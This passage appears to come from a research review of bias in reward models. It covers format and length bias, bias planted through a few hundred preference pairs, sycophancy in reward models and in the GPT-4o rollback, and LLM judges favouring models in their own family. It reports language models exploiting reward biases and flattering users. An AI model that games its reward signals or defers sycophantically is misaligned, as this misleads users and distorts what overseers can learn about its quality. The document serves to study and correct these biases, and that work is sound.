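The smallest model and the Llama model differ mostly in $q$, which more than doubles, while $s$ falls by about a third. That increase in $q$ alone would raise the Qwen3-0.6B model's hard score from 54.8 to about 82. The better models score higher mainly because they identify correct answers more reliably, so style decides fewer pairs. Every model in the table still scores the richer style higher, other things being equal.

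### How a few hundred pairs can implant a format bias

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily new data can strengthen a reward model's preference for formatting by deliberately planting a bias. They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by more than a point and removed every sample that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. A model with no preference for the format would pick the formatted version half the time.

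| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Picks bold version | Picks list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and 0.14% at most 100. The other 99% don't dilute the bias because, like fine-tuning pairs of equal length, they give no evidence against it. The same would be true of a preference checkpoint's millions of pairs if few of them compared a good plain answer with a bad formatted one.

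Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses a lot of bold text and lists, but a reward model built on it was close to neutral about lists and only mildly favoured bold when the preference data contained neither. With the formats left in UltraFeedback, it picked bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. In this experiment, most of the format bias came from the preference pairs rather than the checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train language models. Direct preference optimization on answers sampled once from the starting model raised the share of answers with bold text and lists, even when the reward model had been trained on no planted pairs. Methods that keep sampling new answers during training amplified the bias further. One of them reached the same level of bias after 20,000 pairs as the one-shot version did after 60,000, then exceeded it. Best-of-N sampling also exploited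 the biases. Adding a list is much easier for a language model than improving the content, so the model learns to add lists first.

The planted pairs differed only in formatting. In ordinary data, formatted answers also differ in content, so the same share of biased pairs would probably produce a weaker bias. Zhang and colleagues planted the pairs in the training data of a reward model built on an ordinary language model. Nobody appears to have tested whether a preference checkpoint resists such pairs better than its plain backbone does when they are added to the fine-tuning data.

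Their survey of public reward models does include one real case of a format bias passing through a checkpoint. FsfairX is a Llama-based model trained on about 700,000 pairs. The makers of the OffsetBias test fine-tuned it on data designed to remove several known biases, and published the result as OffsetBias-RM. Zhang and colleagues ran their format test on both:

| Format | FsfairX picks it | OffsetBias-RM picks it |
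|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| List | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Link | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure") | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The preference for bold text weakened but remained, and the preference for lists grew. The new data targeted other biases and, according to Zhang and colleagues, didn't explicitly consider formatting. No version was fine-tuned from plain Llama on the same data, so it's unknown how much of the list bias came from the checkpoint and how much from the new pairs. Still, training on a debiasing set won't necessarily remove biases that the set wasn't built to target.

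Deleting every pair that contains bold text or lists brought the preferences for both close to 50%, but it also removed 57% of the data and lowered RewardBench scores by 4 to 8 points. An explicit penalty worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with the amount of formatting and the other trained not to. This reduced the preferences to 50.5% for bold and 53% for lists, without a general loss of accuracy.

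### When less length bias means a taste for brevity

If a reward model's scores correlate less with length than they used to, the model may have learned to ignore padding, or it may have learned to penalize long answers, including correct ones that need the space.

In WorldPM's best-of-N tests, Wang and colleagues used successive checkpoints to pick the best of 256 answers from a Qwen chat model. The picks got shorter as training went on, and the 72B model's were shorter than the 7B model's. On Arena Hard, where the instructions tell the LLM judge to value concise answers, performance kept improving until about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's instructions don't mention concision, and there the 72B model did best after only 600,000 pairs. Whether the shift toward shorter answers looks like an improvement therefore depends on the benchmark. Neither benchmark measures whether the shorter picks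 were more often correct.

A controlled test by Fein and colleagues found overcorrection in several newer models. For grade-school maths problems, they generated a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding shouldn't change which answer scores higher. An old reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chat era, barely beat chance on the unpadded pairs but picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. The test also covered four newer models, three from Skywork's second generation and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Several of these showed the reverse pattern, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Few users would prefer the wrong answer, though they may well dislike one padded to nearly three times its length.

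This result differs from RM-Bench, where the same Skywork models score the richer style higher, possibly because the two tests lengthen answers in different ways. RM-Bench compares concise answers with detailed and formatted ones, while Fein and colleagues padded a maths solution that was already complete. A model can give higher scores for detail and lower scores for padding, and a single correlation with length would average the two effects.

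A correlation between length and score that pools answers to different prompts can suggest a length bias the model doesn't have. For example, answers to a simple question might run to about 100 tokens and score around 5, while answers to a harder one run to about 600 tokens and score around 7. Pooling them gives a slope of 0.4 points per 100 tokens, even if length has no effect on how the model scores answers to the same question. In that case, subtracting 0.4 points per 100 tokens as a correction would introduce a bias toward shorter answers.

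Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem with a published length correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Within prompts, however, all four modern models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were further from zero than before.

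Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's internal vector that separates padded from concise answers, and remove it before computing the final score. For the DeBERTa model, this reduced the pooled correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork's Llama model, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, which is the desired change for a model that had been penalizing long answers. The within-prompt correlation, which matters for best-of-N, fell from an average of 0.10 to 0.04 across the five models on AlpacaEval.

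Even a length correction that works as intended can harm the language model trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork's Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change in either case, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. The penalized model's answers also became more confident, since hedging takes words. The penalty came from outside the reward model, but a reward model that had learned to prefer short answers could have the same effect.

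Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can separate a real correction from an overcorrection. In their proof, the same reward model and benchmark lead to success or failure depending only on which language model training starts from. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that too little was reported about each to establish that it had worked. The same limit applies to WorldPM's style-controlled scores. WorldPM's reinforcement learning run comes closer to the evidence needed, but Wang and colleagues don't report how long the trained model's answers were.

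### Length patterns in the tests themselves

A benchmark can favor reward models that prefer longer or shorter answers if its correct answers tend to be longer or shorter. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in MBPP-Plus, the short coding problems in PPE, after noticing that scores on it were unusually volatile. Four language models each supplied correct and incorrect programs, and the phi coefficient between being correct and being longer was +0.05 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.12 for Llama-3-8B, −0.13 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku.

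By the conversion given earlier, a phi of −0.62 means that the shorter of two Haiku programs is the correct one about 81% of the time. A reward model could therefore score 81% on those pairs by always picking the shorter program. If the four models supplied equal numbers of pairs, the same rule would score about 60% on the whole set and about 53% without Haiku, which Wang and colleagues excluded. With Haiku included, a reward model that has come to prefer shorter programs will seem to have become better at judging code.

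RewardBench has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that few of its pairs have a list or bold text in only one answer. The most common case, a list only in the rejected answer, makes up 8.4% of the safety pairs. A reward model with a strong format bias can therefore still score well. Their own model picked lists 92.5% of the time and scored 98.3% on RewardBench's chat questions.

Some newer tests select pairs that a length-biased model would get wrong. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one such test, Arena-StyleConflict, from Chatbot Arena votes. It keeps pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The test detects a bias toward length well, but a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score. RM-Bench's hard condition, which *BiasReducer* also uses, has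 a similar problem when reported alone. A test also needs pairs in which the longer answer deserves to win, with accuracy on those pairs reported separately, as in Wang and colleagues' split of the StackExchange votes.

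## Whether sycophancy, vagueness and jargon are inherited

A short program can count an answer's tokens and bullet points, but it can't measure flattery. Opening with "You're right" is sycophantic only when the user is wrong, so testing for sycophancy requires knowing whether the user's claim is true. Whether an answer is vague or full of jargon depends on the reader, since a term that is precise to a cardiologist may mean nothing to a patient.

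WorldPM's style control covers only length and formatting, so the adjusted scores wouldn't reveal a learned preference for flattery. We can't infer one from the results on length either. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that padding and sycophancy lie close together inside a reward model, and that a language model trained to exploit one also does more of the other. But the link in Lamparth and colleagues' own results was toward shorter answers.

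Reward models may also have biases that nobody has thought to look for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine guesses about what a reward model favours. They found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### Rewriting answers to isolate one trait

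*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five traits: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. The sycophancy questions state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

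Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the human label. The judges were crowdworkers for every trait except vagueness. The vagueness questions concerned language-processing research, and the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

The four reward models in the study were all trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. On average, their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. They picked the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance, while people picked it 20.9% of the time. They picked the vague answer about 61% of the time.

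On sycophancy, the reward models were not much better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the more agreeable answer. They disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Their overall rate was not inflated, since people picked the more agreeable answer about half the time and the models did so slightly less often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs to see whether the training data explains these results. When only one answer used a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five traits correlated on average −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their data.

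The training labels could plausibly explain why the models differ from people on lists and jargon. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, however, the correlations in the labels were close to those in people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. If the labels leaned the same way people do, something else may have caused the difference, such as the backbone or another feature that often accompanies vagueness. Training a model on balanced labels would test this, but the study only fine-tuned finished reward models.

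For that fine-tuning, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per trait. The table shows the changes in percentage points, along with how far the human judges agreed with one another:

| Trait | Change in how often models pick it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) | Agreement among judges |
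|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 71.9% |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 80.7% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74.1% |

The remedy clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, and average RewardBench scores barely changed. For sycophancy, the models' disagreement with people rose slightly, but well within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this rise overcorrection, because the models picked agreeable answers less often than people did even before the remedy.

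The last column also suggests that the human labels for sycophancy are close to random, since three judges tossing coins would score 75% on this measure. GPT-4o's instructions were to make the answers more agreeable without overdoing it, and people may differ on whether they like mild agreement. No remedy could score much better against labels like these.

These results are encouraging for a developer who knows that a checkpoint doesn't penalize jargon, since fewer than a thousand pairs may fix most of the problem. They don't show whether the checkpoint caused it. Two of the four reward models, the GRMs, started from preference checkpoints, but the main results average all four. The GRMs also differ from the other two in size and training method, so even separate scores wouldn't isolate the checkpoint's effect.

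### Where a taste for agreement could come from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like to be agreed with and reward models learn this from their choices. Much of the early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, which predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With the other features equal, people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs.

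Later work complicates this explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated justified agreement from the unjustified kind. They had a language model rate how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid, and its verdicts matched human ones about 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

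| User's claim | Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people reward agreement only weakly, and often where it is appropriate. This fits Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest gap there is for wrong moral claims. Since PPE uses Arena votes as a benchmark, favouring unjustified agreement could raise a reward model's score.

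A reward model can also learn sycophancy from examples where agreeing with the user was justified. If users are right in most pairs, a fixed bonus for agreeing lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, and the reward model will also give that bonus when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility.

Labels from language models may favor sycophancy more than human labels do. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time. Giving the labeling model written instructions against sycophancy doesn't necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model rewarded sycophancy even though it was fitted to preference labels from Gemma, which had followed a constitution that explicitly discourages it.

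The backbone is another possible source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of three open language models from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a benchmark of personal advice and moral dilemmas, supervised fine-tuning raised the scores from 41–53% to 75–84%.

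Many reward models start from language models that have been through this stage, so they could inherit sycophancy before training on any preference pairs. But Yang and colleagues measured what language models write, and a model that writes flattering answers won't necessarily score them highly once it has a scalar head. Their result also doesn't fully rule out preference data as a source of the sycophancy, because example answers often come from older chat models, which may have become sycophantic through their own preference training.

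### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

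A change in weighting alone can make the combined reward favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the ratings signal adds 2. Flattery loses 0.4 points overall if the weights are 80% and 20%, but gains 0.2 if they are 60% and 40%.

OpenAI's offline evaluations and small user trial both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that user feedback can make a deployed model agree with users more, although OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of the feedback from the effects of its other changes. It isn't evidence about preference-trained checkpoints, because OpenAI doesn't say which weights its reward models started from.

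### Tests of open reward models

The most direct test of current reward models comes from Fein and colleagues. They took questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, meaning that it scored the right option highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt ("I think the answer is …"). The table shows how often the model then scored the suggested answer highest:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
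|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The three Skywork models were trained on the same preference pairs, so the differences among them come from the backbone, including its size. At 8 billion parameters, the Qwen3 version was less affected by wrong suggestions than the Llama version, even though the Llama version was more accurate on the benchmarks and less affected by formatting. Low sensitivity to style therefore doesn't guarantee low sycophancy.

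Preference data may matter more than the backbone family. The Skywork and Allen Institute models both use Llama 3.1 8B but differ by more than 27 points, while Skywork's Llama and Qwen3 models of the same size differ by 7. The two developers also used different training settings, which may explain part of the larger gap.

Some of the errors may not be sycophancy. Without a suggestion, every model would score 100% on these questions, because Fein and colleagues selected them that way. Skywork's Llama model drops to 89.3% when the user suggests the right answer, so the extra sentence seems to disturb its ranking even when deferring to the user would give the right answer. The Allen Institute model barely drops, so its 58.3% looks more like real deference to the user.

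That deference helps when the user is right. When the Allen Institute model had got a question wrong, a correct suggestion from the user fixed its answer 70 to 96% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 27 to 50% for Skywork's Llama model. Sycophancy is therefore hard to remove without losing this benefit. When Fein and colleagues deleted the direction for user agreement from Skywork's smallest model, the share of wrong suggestions it followed on grade-school maths fell from 60% to 42%, but the share of its mistakes that correct suggestions fixed also fell, from 69% to 25%.

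He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, come closest to testing what further preference training does. They fine-tuned three finished reward models on general preference pairs, and separately on an equal number of pairs designed to counter biases such as padding and polished, expert-sounding language. The table shows accuracy on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench, a benchmark from *HARVE* (2026):

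| Reward model | Before | After general pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

General preference data made all three models slightly worse on sycophancy while their overall benchmark scores rose, so a developer watching only the overall score would have missed the decline. The scores all fit a set of 210 items, which would make the drops 5, 11 and 7 items. The experiment didn't include a plain backbone trained on the same pairs, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the starting reward model.

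*reward-lens* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Skywork. A Skywork model and ArmoRM both strongly penalized sycophancy, but the test used only two pairs. No published test of sycophancy, vagueness or jargon appears to cover WorldPM or the models fine-tuned from it.

### What a checkpoint trained on forum votes might pass on

In Chatbot Arena, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers. Most StackExchange voters are other readers, who gain nothing from flattery of the asker and often reward an answer that points out a mistake in the question. This is a good reason to expect less sycophancy from WorldPM than from a checkpoint trained on chat ratings.

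The asker still has some influence on WorldPM's labels, because an accepted answer gets an extra point, which can break a tie between two answers with equal votes. On a programming site, though, acceptance often just means the code worked.

The subject matter is a bigger limitation. People voting on programming and mathematics answers seldom have to choose between comforting someone and telling them they behaved badly. Pairs that don't differ in emotional validation do little to change how the model scores it, just as pairs of equal length do little to change how it scores length. A checkpoint trained on these votes might therefore learn to favour factual corrections while keeping any preference for validation it inherited from its backbone. Fine-tuning it on chat votes could then strengthen that preference.

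Forum votes could worsen the bias toward jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to add jargon for "a technically proficient audience", which describes StackExchange's voters fairly well. Vague answers probably do badly there, since people want code that runs. Both points are guesses based on who votes and what they vote on, and no experiment has tested them.

No published study compares these traits in reward models built with and without a preference-trained checkpoint. WorldPM's UltraFeedback version is already public, so the comparison would only require fine-tuning plain Qwen2.5-72B in the same way, then giving both models the wrong-suggestion test and the rewritten pairs for jargon and vagueness. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

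The tests would also need to be larger than the 100 pairs per trait that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. Reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 25% in how often a model follows wrong suggestions requires roughly 1,300 questions per model, or fewer if both models get the same questions. Fein and colleagues' test sets are large enough for that. Also testing WorldPM before fine-tuning would show whether a bias was already in the checkpoint or came from the UltraFeedback pairs.

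## Whether labels made by models pass on those models' tastes

A reward model can also pick up a bias from whatever chose the better answer in each training pair. In Skywork's pipeline, reward models and LLM judges make many of those choices. Wang and colleagues tried similar filtering while building WorldPM but abandoned it. They argue that a reward model used as a filter keeps the pairs that fit its own criteria, so a model trained on those pairs learns the filter's criteria instead of people's preferences.

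### Filtering forum votes with a reward model

Wang and colleagues started out believing that forum votes were full of noise. They had an earlier Qwen reward model with 72 billion parameters score both answers in each pair, and dropped every pair in which the rejected answer scored higher. Then they trained a 7B model on what was left. The table shows its accuracy without and with the filter:

| Test | Quora | StackExchange |
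|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60.2 → 62.2 | 62.8 → 63.5 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 57.7 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 64.1 |
| RMB | 66.1 → 76.1 | 76.7 → 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 → 85.4 | 84.4 → 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 → 74.4 | 72.5 → 73.5 |

The filter helped a great deal with the Quora data but hardly at all with the StackExchange data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to StackExchange's stricter moderation, which leaves less for a filter to remove.

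The kind of label error may matter as well as the amount. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a fifth of the labels then flip at random. A still wins 68% of the comparisons, so with enough pairs the Bradley–Terry loss gives the same ranking with smaller score differences. Removing random errors reduces the number of pairs needed but doesn't change the ranking. Errors that follow a pattern, such as upvotes for a famous writer or a funny story, can change the ranking even with many pairs. If Quora data has more of these patterned errors, a filter has more to correct there.

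After filtering, the Quora and StackExchange models score within 1.3 points of each other on every test, down from gaps of up to 15 points. We'd expect this if the filter now supplies the labels. It keeps only pairs whose label agrees with its own ranking, so the votes affect only which pairs are in the set.

Wang and colleagues then sorted StackExchange pairs by how far the filter scored the voters' choice above the other answer, and trained a separate model on each band. Each column of the table is one band, and the negative bands hold the pairs that the filter would throw away. In the negative bands, the numbers in brackets are 100 minus the accuracy, which is the model's accuracy with all its choices reversed.

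| Test | 2.8 to 10 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.7 | −1.6 to 0 | −10 to −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 62.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 38.1 (61.9) | 37.3 (62.7) |
| PPE, checkable answers | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 36.0 (64.0) | 35.0 (65.0) |
| RMB | 76.6 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 24.9 (75.1) | 23.0 (77.0) |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 20.3 (79.7) | 15.8 (84.2) |
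| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 23.7 (76.3) | 24.6 (75.4) |

A model trained on the pairs that the filter most strongly rejected scores 15.8% on RewardBench, where random guessing would score 50%. If its choices are reversed, it does about as well as the models trained on accepted pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rejected pairs contain just as much information, but in the opposite direction. They argue that the contradictions in forum votes are real human preferences, and that a large model should be left to learn what those preferences have in common.

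Much of this striking result follows from how they sorted the pairs. In the rejected bands, every label is the opposite of the filter's ranking, so reversing the model's choices recovers that ranking. In effect, all six models learned from the same labeller. The table therefore supports the claim that filtering replaces the voters' judgment with the filter's. It doesn't show that the filter's judgment is worse, because the numbers would look the same if the voters had been wrong about those pairs.

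Liu and colleagues at Skywork saw the same pattern when they reversed their discarded pairs and benchmark scores went up, but they call it correction. The two groups disagree about whether to trust the filter or the label when they conflict, and the answer may differ between their datasets. WorldPM's filter overrode human votes, whereas Skywork's filters often overrode labels from other language models, and Liu and colleagues had people check the results. In that check, the reward model trained only on human-verified pairs did well by itself, and people agreed with 84% of the labels it kept and 88% of its reversals. Combining two first-generation Skywork reward models worked no better than using the stronger one alone, so agreement between two closely related models adds little, and the filter was reliable because of the human-verified data. Wang and colleagues report no human check of their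 filter.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a stricter test of whether filtering passes on the filter's criteria. If it does, models trained on differently filtered data should come to resemble their filters. They filtered 2 million StackExchange pairs with the Qwen reward model and, separately, with Athene-70B, a reward model from another developer. Athene scores 8.4 points higher than Qwen on RMB and 5.1 points lower on RM-Bench. The two 7B models trained on the filtered sets differ in the same directions, but by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The Qwen filter also scores just 72.3% on RMB, below the 75.6% of a 7B model trained on unfiltered votes, yet filtering with it raised the 7B model's score to 76.9%. So the 7B model didn't simply copy its filter. But benchmark accuracy is a rough measure of resemblance, and two models could share a taste that these benchmarks don't measure.

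Forum answers also give a filter little opportunity to favour its own relatives, since people wrote them.

### When models write the answers too

Skywork's data is different because language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of SynPref-40M. A judge can favour model-family style, the recognizable style of one developer's models. This bias affects the comparison only when the two answers come from different families. If one model wrote both, any bonus for its style goes to both answers and cancels out.

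Liu and colleagues found early on that different language models show "strong annotation bias" when they label pairs of answers. Their pipeline has three defences, each for a different problem. One is to randomize the order of the two answers, which keeps a judge's bias towards the first answer from systematically favouring either one but does not reduce its bias towards certain styles.

The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, among others, and pooling their votes dilutes each one's favouritism towards its own model family. If three judges from different families each add 0.6 points to answers from their own family, averaging their scores gives each family's answers an extra 0.2 points. This advantage cancels out when those families are compared with each other, but a human-written answer starts 0.2 points behind. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all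 the judges share, such as one for polished formatting.

The human-labelled examples that the judges see are the only defence that brings in information from outside the models. They seem to help a lot. Liu and colleagues had various combinations of people and models relabel their human-verified pairs and counted how often the new label matched the old one:

| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
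|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

On subjective pairs, where taste can affect the choice most, unguided models disagreed with the verified label 37% of the time. The annotators who made the verified labels could consult chatbots, which may partly explain why people working without such tools matched those labels less often than the guided models did.

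### The reward model that preferred the smaller Llama

Skywork's curators had already distrusted the scores of one labeller, the open reward model ArmoRM, when they built the company's first dataset of 80,000 pairs (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). Almost three quarters of the pairs come from Magpie, a set of collections in which a Llama model wrote the prompts and then five answers to each one. ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

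Liu and colleagues averaged ArmoRM's two scores for each pair and kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. They noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from Llama 3 8B higher than answers from Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are far stronger models. They suspected a rating bias in ArmoRM, probably because the larger models' answers were unlike those it had trained on. They therefore subtracted 0.1 from all the 8B model's scores and 0.05 from those of Llama 3 70B, so that the distributions lined up in the order they expected. Each of the three collections started with about 98,000 pairs. The final dataset has 29,682 from Llama 3.1 70B, 2,030 from Llama 3 70B and 42 from the 8B model.

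ArmoRM's own backbone is Llama 3 8B, so it may be favouring answers from the model most closely related to it. But each Llama model generated its own prompts, and the 8B model's answers may have deserved their scores if its prompts were easier. Having all three models answer the same prompts would show whether ArmoRM favours the 8B model. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison, and say they didn't look for the best size of correction.

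The correction also changed only which pairs entered the dataset. Subtracting 0.1 from both answers' scores doesn't change the difference between them, so ArmoRM's scores still determine the labels on all the Magpie pairs, which make up 59,539 of the dataset's 81,973 pairs. Both answers in a Magpie pair come from the same Llama model, so a reward model can't directly learn from these labels to prefer one model family over another, though it can learn any other taste that ArmoRM used to tell a model's best answer from its worst.

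### Preference leakage

The most systematic evidence on favouritism between related models is about LLM judges, not reward models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a judge favours language models trained on the judge's own answers.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a student model on each set of answers, starting from versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B that had no previous chat training. The three original models then judged the students against each other in pairs, on the 500 questions of Arena Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval.

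To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compare the win rates that two judges give the same student. Write $W_{AA}$ for the win rate of model A's student when A is the judge and $W_{AB}$ for its win rate when B is the judge. The student's gain from having a related judge is

$$\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A}, \qquad \bar{W}_A = \frac{W_{AA} + W_{AB}}{2}$$

and the preference leakage score is the average of this gain over the two students. A score of 23.6%, for instance, could mean that each judge awards its own student 61.8% of the wins while the other judge awards that student 38.2%.

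| Pair of models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges evaluate the same answers, which largely rules out the possibility that apparent favouritism only reflects a better model. If GPT-4o's student wrote better answers, Gemini should favour them too.

The score also doesn't distinguish mutual favouritism from one biased judge. Two judges that each give their own student 60% of the wins produce a score of 20%, while a neutral judge paired with one that gives its own student 70% produces 20.8%. Both large effects involve Gemini. Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but with only three models, it could equally be that Gemini is unusual, or that GPT-4o and Llama write so much alike that neither can favour its own student.

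The effect shrinks quickly as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote the answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the judges for the first pair with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the models that wrote the answers, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. Training through an intermediate model weakened the effect much less. When a student wrote the training answers for a new student, the original judges still favoured the new student, with scores of 19 to 22%.

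Those students all imitated answers. One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closer to how reward models learn, which is from labels. They fine-tuned a model on human-written answers, had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between two existing answers to every prompt, and trained on the choices with direct preference optimization. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, about a fifth of the score for copied answers. It was 7.7% on Arena Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, the latter barely above what pairs with no clear leakage show by chance.

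Labels seem to pass on a labeller's taste, though much more weakly than the labeller's own writing does. I wouldn't treat 5.2% as a ceiling for reward models, because Li and colleagues measured how the students write after learning from the labels, whereas a reward model is trained to reproduce the labeller's choices. If the labeller favours a model family, the reward model lowers its loss by favouring it too.

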